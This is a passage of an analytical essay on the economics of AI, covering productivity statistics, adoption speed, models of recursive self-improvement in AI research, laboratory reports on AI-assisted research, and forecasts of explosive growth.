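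On the day Anthropic released that model, *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. The contrast with the Remote Labor Index is partly misleading, because the estimate covers spending on construction and equipment, which would have raised GDP by about as much even if the servers had never been used. The estimate is small mainly because of imports. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds to other countries' output.

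Furman sees signs of productivity gains from AI that are "debatable and not large". One reason is that official statistics can't yet reflect a model that came out in November.

In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) gives another reason, which he calls the verification tax. A spreadsheet does its arithmetic reliably, but AI can make plausible errors, so someone with the right expertise has to check its work. In April, a leading New York law firm had to answer for invented citations that opposing lawyers had found in its court filing. The time spent checking must therefore be subtracted from the time AI saves on drafting.

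The time needed to check an AI's work affects how much time a better model saves. Suppose a project takes a professional 20 hours, checking the AI's version takes four, and the professional redoes the whole project if the AI has failed. With a success rate of *p*, the average time per project is 4 + 20 × (1 − *p*) hours.

| AI's success rate | Average hours of human work per project |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 23.5 |
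| 20% | 20 |
| 41.3% | 15.7 |
| 80% | 8 |
| 100% | 4 |

On these assumptions, using AI wastes time when its success rate is below 20 per cent. The best agent of October 2025 would have made the professional slower, and the best one of November 2026 would save about a fifth of the work. AI can therefore improve for years without raising output and then start to raise it within months, even if users adopt it at once. That weakens premise 4 as a forecast, because unreliable AI, rather than slow institutions, may have caused part of the past delay. A failed attempt is often partly usable, which would lower the threshold.

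The last row supports Frey. Even perfect AI can't make the project more than five times as fast while a person spends four hours checking it, so verification limits the gain. How much checking slows the work depends on the task. Frey cites a study of customer support, where answers are fairly standard and easy to judge, in which AI raised productivity by about 14 per cent. In a trial with experienced programmers working on their own software, AI made them about 19 per cent slower because they spent time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. They used tools from early 2025, so that figure is weak evidence about today's agents, but the same causes of delay still apply to some degree.

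Checking can get easier too. A computer can verify a mathematical proof, and tests catch many programming errors. If AI became reliable enough, firms could inspect a sample of its work, as factories do with their products. Frey thinks such changes also require clear records, professional standards, insurance and court rules, which take much longer to develop than a new model. He adds that firms that hire fewer junior staff may later lack the experts to do the checking.

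### What the productivity figures show

In a July interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Furman calculated that American labour productivity (output per hour) has grown by an average of 2.1 per cent a year since the end of 2019. That adds up to about 14 per cent, of which he thinks AI may account for roughly half a percentage point.

The latest surge in productivity looks weaker after adjustment. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares two measures for the year to the first quarter of 2026. Labour productivity grew by about 2.5 per cent, but total factor productivity grew by 0.07 per cent after the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco removed the effect of working people and machines harder. Temporary effort doesn't explain the whole gap, because labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment, and total factor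 productivity excludes that gain. The boom in computer investment could therefore raise labour productivity without raising total factor productivity.

The timing of the gains and the industries they came from do not point clearly to AI either. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup stems mostly from causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, trace most of it to a small set of industries. Productivity has tended to grow faster in industries that use more AI, but this explains little of the national change.

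Some economists read the numbers more favourably. Alex Imas changed his mind in March after statisticians revised the figures upwards, and wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the data were showing signs of gains from AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of McElheran's co-authors, argued in February that productivity had taken off and that the "harvest phase" of the J-curve had begun (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The weak figure for the first quarter of 2026 counts against the harvest phase having begun by then, although a single year's productivity data is noisy and may be revised.

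In the four-country survey, nine in ten executives saw no effect of AI on jobs or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three, or less than half a point a year. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found American executives more positive, though they perceived larger gains than were measured. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. That result supports premise 4 and weakens premises 2 and 3 together, since it suggests that the gains are still modest but are not mostly savings on existing work.

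Small improvements might not add up to a national one. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that experiments usually measure a single task, such as writing code, while the steps that limit output may be elsewhere. Statistics can also miss gains. In services, statisticians often infer output from revenue, so if AI makes legal advice cheaper, a firm that serves more clients for the same total fees may appear to have produced nothing extra.

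Furman forecasts that productivity growth will rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 per cent a year, far below the 10 per cent that some in Silicon Valley hope for. After a decade, output per hour would be about 10 per cent higher than it would have been at the old rate. He thinks perhaps one firm in ten has already learned to use AI very productively, while most have hardly started and some are in the dip of the J-curve.

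### Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

The AI Futures Project argues that the essay studies the wrong users, because the boldest adopters, rather than the most careful, set the pace. Hospitals were slow to install specialised prediction tools, but doctors simply started using ChatGPT. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used it for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

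Narayanan and Kapoor reply that making AI available to millions of people is only one step in its diffusion. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for jobs like transcribing notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up one percentage point from 2023. The 12 and 76 per cent figures are too far apart to settle how doctors use AI, and both are old. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the popular comparison between ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months, and Facebook and Netflix, which took far longer. A social network is of little use until a user's friends have joined, and Netflix started with few films. ChatGPT then apparently took about a year to add its second 100 million users.

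The comparison with personal computers is also disputed. Generative AI reached 40 per cent of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20 per cent within three. But computers were expensive, and their owners probably used them for more hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from 2026, calls search engines, social media and smartphones fairer comparisons, and these spread over years rather than decades. It also notes that surveys of adults miss the AI that companies build into their own systems.

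The critics are probably right about how quickly businesses first use AI. Electric motors took 20 years to go from 5% of American factory power to half, and AI may take less time to reach half of all businesses. But the figure for motors measures their share of the work, and the nearest equivalent for AI is its share of working time or output. By that measure, most of the economy has barely begun to adopt AI.

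### Workers that fit into existing jobs

A tool usually requires people to change how they work, while a new colleague can learn how the office runs. The AI Futures Project thinks AI is more like the colleague, so a lawyer can hand it a task as she would to a paralegal. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) goes further and argues that a fully general AI could also do any new jobs that its arrival created.

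AI that can join a workplace like a new colleague would speed up early use more than adaptation. It would still have to learn things that nobody has written down, and somebody would remain legally responsible for its work. Putting AI into existing jobs may also bring only small gains, as when factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. If the big gains require redesigning the work, easy installation won't deliver them. The critics' best answer is that capable AI, unlike an electric motor, could also plan the redesign.

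Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that in fields such as law, both sides use any new productivity to fight harder. If AI lets each side in a lawsuit write ten times as many documents, the public gains very little, even though the lawyers are far more productive.

### New firms against old ones

AI can spread without slow companies changing if faster ones replace them. Second Thoughts suggests that start-ups built around AI, or countries with light regulation, could outcompete cautious rivals, much as Uber outcompeted taxi companies while ignoring taxi laws. Most of the least productive French cotton mills closed instead of improving, which supports this idea, as does the finding that younger American plants gained more from AI than older ones.

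How much time new firms save depends on the industry. A new software company can win customers within months, but a new hospital needs buildings, licences and patients' trust. Patients also can't easily move to a country with looser rules. According to the essay, safety law, liability and customers' caution bind new firms as well as old ones. But these limits are partly choices, and a government that feared falling behind could relax them.

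### Whether evidence could refute the view

Narayanan and Kapoor, when asked what the world would look like in 2027, said it would be much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045. They call their central claim, that AI has its effects when people deploy it, almost tautological. They also call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", so if companies quickly and recklessly handed control to AI, it would be unclear whether they had disproved the view or ignored its advice. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that the argument from continuity would have ruled out every unprecedented change in advance.

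The J-curve theory has a similar weakness. Low productivity can count as the initial dip and high productivity as the later gain, so data can't contradict the theory unless someone first specifies when productivity should start to rise.

Narayanan and Kapoor made some testable predictions, such as that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Their critic thinks the evidence has refuted these predictions or soon will. But they concern the limits of AI's ability, not the speed of adoption. Hospitals could still take 20 years to reorganise even if AI beat every human forecaster. Soto and colleagues suggest a sign more relevant to premise 4, which is a widening productivity gap between the industries most and least exposed to AI. By July 2026, productivity trends in the two groups had changed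 little.

Even *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the essay might be completely right about slow diffusion, and is probably closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035. The AI Futures Project mainly objects that an intelligence explosion could begin without most of the economy adopting AI. AI laboratories face little regulation, have expert staff and can use a new model before anyone else can buy it, so they can complete the last two stages in days. Narayanan answers that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, because its effects still have to pass through the slower stages outside.

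## When the process being optimised is AI research

Premise 6 of the optimisation view is that the other premises still hold when AI helps with AI research. AI research is a process that engineers can optimise. But unlike a better model of a steel furnace, a better AI system can help build its successor.

Computers have long helped engineers design better chips. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI may differ by doing more of the work. If it takes over more and more research tasks, each improvement in AI speeds up a larger share of the research.

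### The equation behind the loop

Economists often model research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995, which Ord applies to AI:

*new ideas per year = d · L^m · A^(1−b)*

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, and "new ideas per year" means the speed at which *A* rises. *L* is the amount of research labour and *d* is a constant. The exponent *m* is below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. If *m* is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.74 times as fast. The exponent *b* reflects ideas getting harder to find. With a larger *b*, the percentage growth from a given workforce falls more as *A* rises.

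With human researchers, *L* grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. AI labour is different, because its quantity depends on the software:

*L = C · A*

where *C* is the computing power (compute) available to run AI researchers. If a data centre can run 10,000 AI researchers and their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run 20,000. Putting this into the first equation gives

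*new ideas per year = d · C^m · A^(1+m−b)*

If compute is held constant, this becomes the earlier equation for self-improving AI, with *r* = 1 + *m* − *b*. Growth accelerates if *r* is above 1, so *m* must be larger than *b*. This means the extra labour must contribute more than the growing difficulty takes away.

The equation assumes that AI does all the research, and that better software makes AI researchers cheaper to run but no smarter. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and suggests it may be a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors smarter. Some economists leave AI out of the equation for new knowledge, and *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) gives this as a reason why economists' conclusions differ so much.

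### Acceleration and fading

Suppose *m* is 0.8 and efficiency has just doubled. Twice as many AI researchers make progress 1.74 times as fast. If *b* is 0.5 (*r* = 1.3), harder ideas multiply the growth rate by 0.71, so it ends up 1.23 times as high as before. If *b* is 1.2 (*r* = 0.6), they multiply it by 0.44, so it falls to 0.76 times its old level. The table shows how long efficiency takes to reach various levels if the first doubling takes a year.

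| Efficiency (start = 1) | *b* = 0.5, *r* = 1.3 | *b* = 1.2, *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 4 | 1.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 8 | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| 32 | 3.4 years | 9.4 years |
| 1,024 | 4.7 years | 47 years |

After one doubling, the two cases look the same. At *r* = 1.3, the equation reaches infinity after 5.3 years, though a minimum generation time would prevent that in practice.

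An *r* below 1 rules out an explosion because the loop fades, but progress can still be very abrupt for a few years. Suppose AI suddenly gives a laboratory ten times as much research labour as its staff provided. If *m* is 0.8, progress is at first 6.3 times as fast as before. If *b* is 1.2 and efficiency used to double every year, it would double seven times in about three years, a 128-fold rise, before doublings slowed to more than a year each.

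### Estimates from past research

*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) collects estimates of the ratio *m*/*b* from earlier studies. A ratio above 1 is equivalent to *r* above 1. The last column of the table converts each ratio to *r*, assuming *m* is 0.8.

| Field of research | Estimated *m*/*b* | *r* if *m* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 5 | 1.64 |
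| Software other than chess | about 1.3 | 1.18 |
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.825 | 0.83 |
| The economy as a whole | 0.32 | −0.7 |

The estimates for software fall on both sides of the threshold, so we can't tell from them whether fully automated software research would accelerate or slow down. They also come from periods when people did the research.

The model does not depend on software alone. Better AI can also improve chips and raise output, which pays for more chips. With rounded estimates, growth becomes explosive in the 2025 version if

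*S + 5H + G + 0.5T > 1*

where each letter is the share of tasks that AI has automated: *S* in software research, *H* in chip research, *G* in producing goods and services, and *T* in other technological research. Automating all software research and nothing else gives exactly 1, which is on the boundary. Automating 5 per cent of the tasks in the other three areas as well raises the total to about 1.33, and most of the increase comes from chips.

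The newer paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), simulates the same combination. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere produce a mathematical singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if automation advances fast enough, but critics of the explosion argument doubt that the last research tasks will be automated quickly.

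The assumption that *m* stays constant may be wrong too. In the standard models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand of them or a billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, since researchers can divide a problem into only so many useful parts. If *b* is 0.5 and *m* falls from 0.8 to 0.4 as the workforce grows, *r* falls from 1.3 to 0.9 and the acceleration ends. The paper still concludes that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

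### Is the loop strong enough today?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the loop with recent data. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the compute for training stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, are one point apart on this scale.

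Suppose research effort rises by 10 per cent. In their calculation, software efficiency eventually rises by 10 per cent too, which adds about 0.6 points to the index. The loop sustains itself only if those 0.6 points raise research effort by at least another 10 per cent, or about 15 per cent per point.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, and the index had risen by 16 points. That implies a gain of about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold, which would have required roughly a tenfold gain over those 16 points.

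The comparison is fragile because estimates of how fast software efficiency improves differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research inputs both triple every year. The next table repeats their calculation using other estimates they cite for software efficiency, with the same growth in research inputs.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Extra research effort needed per point |
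|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9 per cent would be enough for acceleration, but 9 per cent is probably too high. It is based on equating a fourfold gain for staff with a fourfold gain in total research effort, although laboratories also spend heavily on compute. If staff account for a third of research effort, roughly their share of model training costs in one estimate, a fourfold gain for them raises the total only 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent per point.

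The average may also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, that would be about 19 per cent per point before any correction for compute. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. This is the best available support for premise 6, but they also conclude that the loop is probably getting stronger, which is a good reason not to project the first conclusion far ahead.

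### Experiments need compute

AI systems doing research need chips both to run and to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A million AI systems sharing the same chips would produce far more ideas than they could test.

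Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models this kind of bottleneck by treating research as a set of essential tasks, like the weak links in the wider economy. In his main example, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and machines account for a third of research spending. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would speed up only 2.25-fold. Those tasks would take no time or money, and the laboratory could move that third of its budget to the remaining tasks.

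Progress could be much faster if machines also took over work that people do now. The table shows the maximum speed-up in the same example, assuming the machines are infinitely capable.

| Share of human research tasks that machines take over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold |
| 50% | 9-fold |
| 90% | 225-fold |

Automating more tasks therefore matters more than making machines more intelligent at tasks they already do. Benjamin Jones expects enormous speed-ups in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, and modest ones in fields where experiments are a large part of the work, such as drug development.

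AI research has features of both, because its experiments run on computers but use a lot of computing time. Suppose a laboratory spends two-thirds of its research budget on compute for experiments and a third on staff. If AI did all the staff's work perfectly and for free, the same formula would again give a 2.25-fold speed-up. That assumes the laboratory could spend the saved salaries on more chips at the old price. If no more chips were available, the speed-up would be 1.5-fold.

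AI could weaken this limit by designing better experiments or making each one use less compute. This works best if small experiments predict results in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that software progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, so some of the best ideas may help only in large training runs. In the extreme case, better software would eventually stop raising capability unless training compute also grew. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily research labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive. The size of the bottleneck is therefore unknown, which leaves much of the case for or against premise 6 unresolved.

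### Training runs, chip factories and laboratories

Training time also limits how often the loop can repeat, even if each round brings a large gain. Training a leading model can take months, and hiring more AI researchers does not make a run already under way finish sooner. More efficient software could shorten the next run, but a company might use the saving to train a larger model instead.

Chips take longer to improve because a new design has to go through a factory, and a new factory takes years to build. In the estimates above, chip research has the strongest feedback, but it is also among the slowest parts of the loop. AI-led chip research could therefore matter greatly over 20 years but have hardly any effect in the first two.

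Outside software, researchers also have to test ideas in the physical world. An AI system can propose a thousand battery materials in an afternoon, but somebody still has to make the promising ones and charge them repeatedly to see how long they last. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish an acceleration in narrow capabilities, such as making AI software more efficient, from one in the broad capabilities that matter to the economy. They think the narrow kind is more likely in the near term, particularly in programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. It could transform AI laboratories long before farms or hospitals, although a narrow system might also discover a method that made AI better at everything.

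### AlphaEvolve

A small version of the loop has already worked. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which Gemini models propose changes to a program. Automated tests score each version, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent.

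The second result is literally recursive self-improvement, because Gemini helped to speed up the training of Gemini. It also shows how limited such a gain can be. If a 23 per cent speed-up in one calculation saves 1 per cent of training time, that calculation took up only about 5 per cent of the total, so even making it instantaneous would save only about 5 per cent. At 1 per cent per round, halving the training time would take 69 rounds.

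Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" from improvements of this kind. AI speeds up the parts of training that are easy to test until those parts are close to perfect or no longer matter much. Progress then slows unless AI starts to improve the harder parts. This applies premise 3, that refinement brings bounded gains, to AI itself. The premise would fail here if AI kept finding new training methods that created new things to refine, as Google's engineers' redesign of their servers did.

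### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is the most detailed account of a laboratory using AI in its own research. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their value.

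The fourfold productivity gain comes from a March poll of 130 research staff. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and there is good reason to distrust such estimates. Experienced programmers in the early-2025 trial believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, although it had slowed them down.

Claude's largest gains are on tasks with a fixed goal. In one test, Claude has to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3-fold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

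Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents the open research problem of whether a weaker AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. They proposed and ran all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

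Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had made an unhelpful choice, and asked Claude for the next step without showing it what happened afterwards. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the researcher's choice or the model's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people chose badly, the result does not mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The rise between models is more informative, though with 129 cases each percentage has a margin of error of about eight or nine points.

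In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The company clearly finds AI useful enough to give it chips that other research could have used. But the share could have risen from 0.1 to 10 per cent or from 0.01 to 1 per cent, and it measures research input rather than output. If the change made total research effort grow much faster without speeding up progress, each unit of effort would have become less productive.

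### Google's two accounts

A measure of a whole laboratory's progress comes closer to testing premise 6. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), which describes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

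A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview described in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. By self-improvement he meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

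Both accounts can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more research effort every year to keep progress steady. AI could supply much of that extra effort, and so keep progress from slowing, without making the index rise any faster. Kavukcuoglu may also have been referring to the most recent months, which an October report could barely cover. The index is the better evidence about acceleration, because "a major factor" does not specify how fast Google would have progressed without AI.

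Across the three companies, the measured gains shrink as the measure comes closer to the whole research process. The gain was 52-fold on a fixed programming task, 8-fold in lines of code and 4-fold in staff's estimates of their output, and there was no significant speed-up in a laboratory's overall progress. The figures come from different companies and measure different things, so they do not form a single series, but a process with weak links would produce this pattern.

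### Narayanan's chain and Lambert's "lossy" improvement

Narayanan argues that people often treat four separate claims as one: that AI does delegated tasks, that it automates a process, that progress gets faster, and that progress becomes explosive. Each of the first three can be true without the next.

Evidence from the laboratories fits this distinction. Anthropic delegates most of its coding to AI, but people still decide which problems matter and which results to trust. Even if AI took over those decisions, a shortage of compute could still hold back progress. Much faster research would still not be an explosion unless *r* were above 1.

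In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is already improving AI, but thinks each round of improvement loses so much to friction that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. One source of friction is that AI is best at improving a single score, while a leading model has to be good at many things at once. Lambert says most of the difficulty in the final stages of training is in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse elsewhere.

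He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents in parallel. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Similar agents also tend to propose similar solutions. These diminishing returns would lower *m* in the equation. The last source of friction is competition for resources, since managers have to decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute and are unlikely to give it all to AI.

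Lambert's frictions are real, but they do not show that progress will be linear. If *m* is 0.8, linear growth in efficiency requires *b* to be 1.8, which is much stronger friction than an *r* just below 1. The choice of scale also matters, because in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation a steady rise in the capability index corresponds to exponential growth in efficiency. Lambert also doubted that AI would soon make the more novel discoveries needed for a new kind of AI. The 3-SAT result has since weakened that doubt for problems whose solutions a computer can check, but it is weaker evidence about choosing a direction for AI research, where it may take months to find out whether a decision was good.

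### How the gaps could close

Each of Narayanan's distinctions describes a gap that AI might eventually close. Anthropic suggests that research judgement may be another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires. It adds that ideas as important as the design behind today's language models arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI already does well. Even if people still had to set the direction, each could direct far more work than before.

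AI could also take over some of the coordination that Lambert considers a bottleneck. One agent could assign tasks to hundreds of others, discard duplicates and pass on only the best results. Anthropic already uses Claude to review code before staff add it, and estimates that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, but missed the rest.

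The compute bottleneck could ease if AI companies earned more money from better AI and spent it on chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model and note that it can work for a single company without any visible effect on the national economy. This loop is slower than one that runs entirely in software, because it depends on power stations, factories and planning permission. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

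So the reply to Narayanan is reasonable, but it depends on several improvements happening at about the same time. AI research needs both good problems and chips, so a shortage of either would limit progress. The estimates of *r* do not settle the matter either, because past research is weak evidence of what happens once humans have no tasks left. In a METR survey in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that growth in effective compute, which combines hardware and software progress, would triple by 2029. Skilled general forecasters gave 8 per cent.

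### Measurements that would show an explosion starting

More lines of code or higher benchmark scores would not be enough, because laboratories are also buying more chips and hiring more people. Each of the three gaps needs its own measurement.

| Question | Useful measurement |
|---|---|
| Does AI carry out the research process or only tasks within it? | Share of technical advances that AI makes without a person choosing the problem or correcting the work |
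| Is progress faster because of AI? | Yearly gain in software efficiency, adjusted for growth in staff and compute |
| Does the speed-up feed on itself? | Extra research effort from each additional point of capability, compared across several generations of models |

Laboratories could publish much of the relevant data without revealing how their models work. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how fast their software efficiency is growing and what shares of research spending go to staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. There is almost no public data on that last share. Ord proposes that laboratories also report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

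A laboratory could measure the compute bottleneck directly by randomly giving some teams more AI labour, some more compute for experiments and some both, then comparing how much each team improved a model. If extra AI labour helped only the teams that also got extra compute, the bottleneck would be severe. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

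If Google's capability index started to rise faster while compute and staff grew at their usual pace, that would probably be an early sign that AI was speeding up research. An explosion would require each new generation of models to speed up research by more than the one before, even after the easiest gains were gone.

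## Forecasts of growth and what they assume

A breakthrough in AI research would not necessarily cause a jump in economic growth. Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's studies of AI's economic effects, told Michigan Public in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that even amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it. Output also depends on equipment, materials and customers. A forecast of "abrupt" change therefore needs to include a numerical estimate of growth as well as a claim about AI.

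### Three thresholds

Forecasters mostly use growth thresholds of 10, 15 or 30 per cent a year. The table shows the effect of sustaining these rates and two others discussed below.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years (start = 1) | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 | 17 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 8.1 | 66 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 | 2,600 |

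Several East Asian economies grew by around 12 per cent a year at their peak in the twentieth century, but they were catching up with richer countries. A threshold also needs to specify how long the growth lasts, because one year of 15 per cent growth leaves people 15 per cent richer, while 15 such years leave them eight times as rich.

### Levels before rates

The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas think people name high growth rates too casually. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they suggest first asking how much richer we will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich requires growth of only 4.7 per cent a year, the fastest annual rate the United States achieved in the dot-com boom of the 1990s. Becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 per cent a year.

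Growth would probably rise gradually, so it would have to be above the average in later years. If output grew 2 per cent a year for the first five years, it would have to grow about 6.1 per cent a year for the next ten to double by year 15.

Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI capability is already happening. They still consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline. Their argument is not that economic theory forbids faster growth. An ordinary textbook model produces an explosion once machines replace workers, but they think it does so only if five assumptions all hold:

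1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI has automated, and not on things that need human workers or scarce materials.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
5. Automated research makes technology advance explosively.

Moll has also bet on his view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if American output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises at least 15 per cent within a year by the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and another sceptic. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so if output fell 10 per cent in a recession and then rose 15 per cent, it would be 3.5 per cent above its old peak and MacAskill's side would not win.

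The stakes imply a 20 per cent chance of fast growth, but neither side has to believe that figure. Two people who put the chance at 5 per cent and 30 per cent could take opposite sides and both expect to make money. A win for Moll would not show that AI had only refined existing processes, because he would still win if the economy grew by 12 per cent a year, which would double its size about every six years.

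### Who would buy the output

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas illustrates the problem of demand with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants at most ten of each a day. When machines take over the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves and can afford more fish than before. When machines also take over the groves, the workers earn nothing. The machines could supply 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200.

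In his model, people buy a basic amount whatever their income and spend part of each dollar they earn. Workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and owners 20 cents. With 60 per cent of income going to workers, the average is 62 cents. If basic spending is 38, total output is

*38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100*

Suppose AI then cuts workers' share of income to 5 per cent and prices by 30 per cent. Average spending falls to 23.5 cents per dollar. If people already have nearly all they want, basic spending rises only to 40, and output becomes

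*40 / (1 − 0.235) ≈ 52*

The economy could produce far more than before, yet output almost halves.

Imas does not expect this to happen. Output would stay at 100 if basic spending doubled to 76.5, and people have often found new things to want, such as air conditioning and foreign travel. If workers' share fell only to 45 per cent, basic spending of 48.5 would be enough to keep output at 100. Governments could also give everyone a stake in the machines through a public investment fund. Weak demand is therefore a better reason to expect disappointing growth than to expect a shrinking economy.

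Owners who don't spend their income can invest it, which also creates demand. But in a version of the model that includes this, investment would have to rise from 15 per cent of output to more than 50 per cent to keep output steady. Imas finds that unrealistic unless there are many more profitable projects. People who expect explosive growth think there will be, because machines that can do any job are worth building in enormous numbers. In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), the Foundation for American Innovation replies that an economy that invested only in more capital would end up with the equivalent of China's empty "ghost cities".

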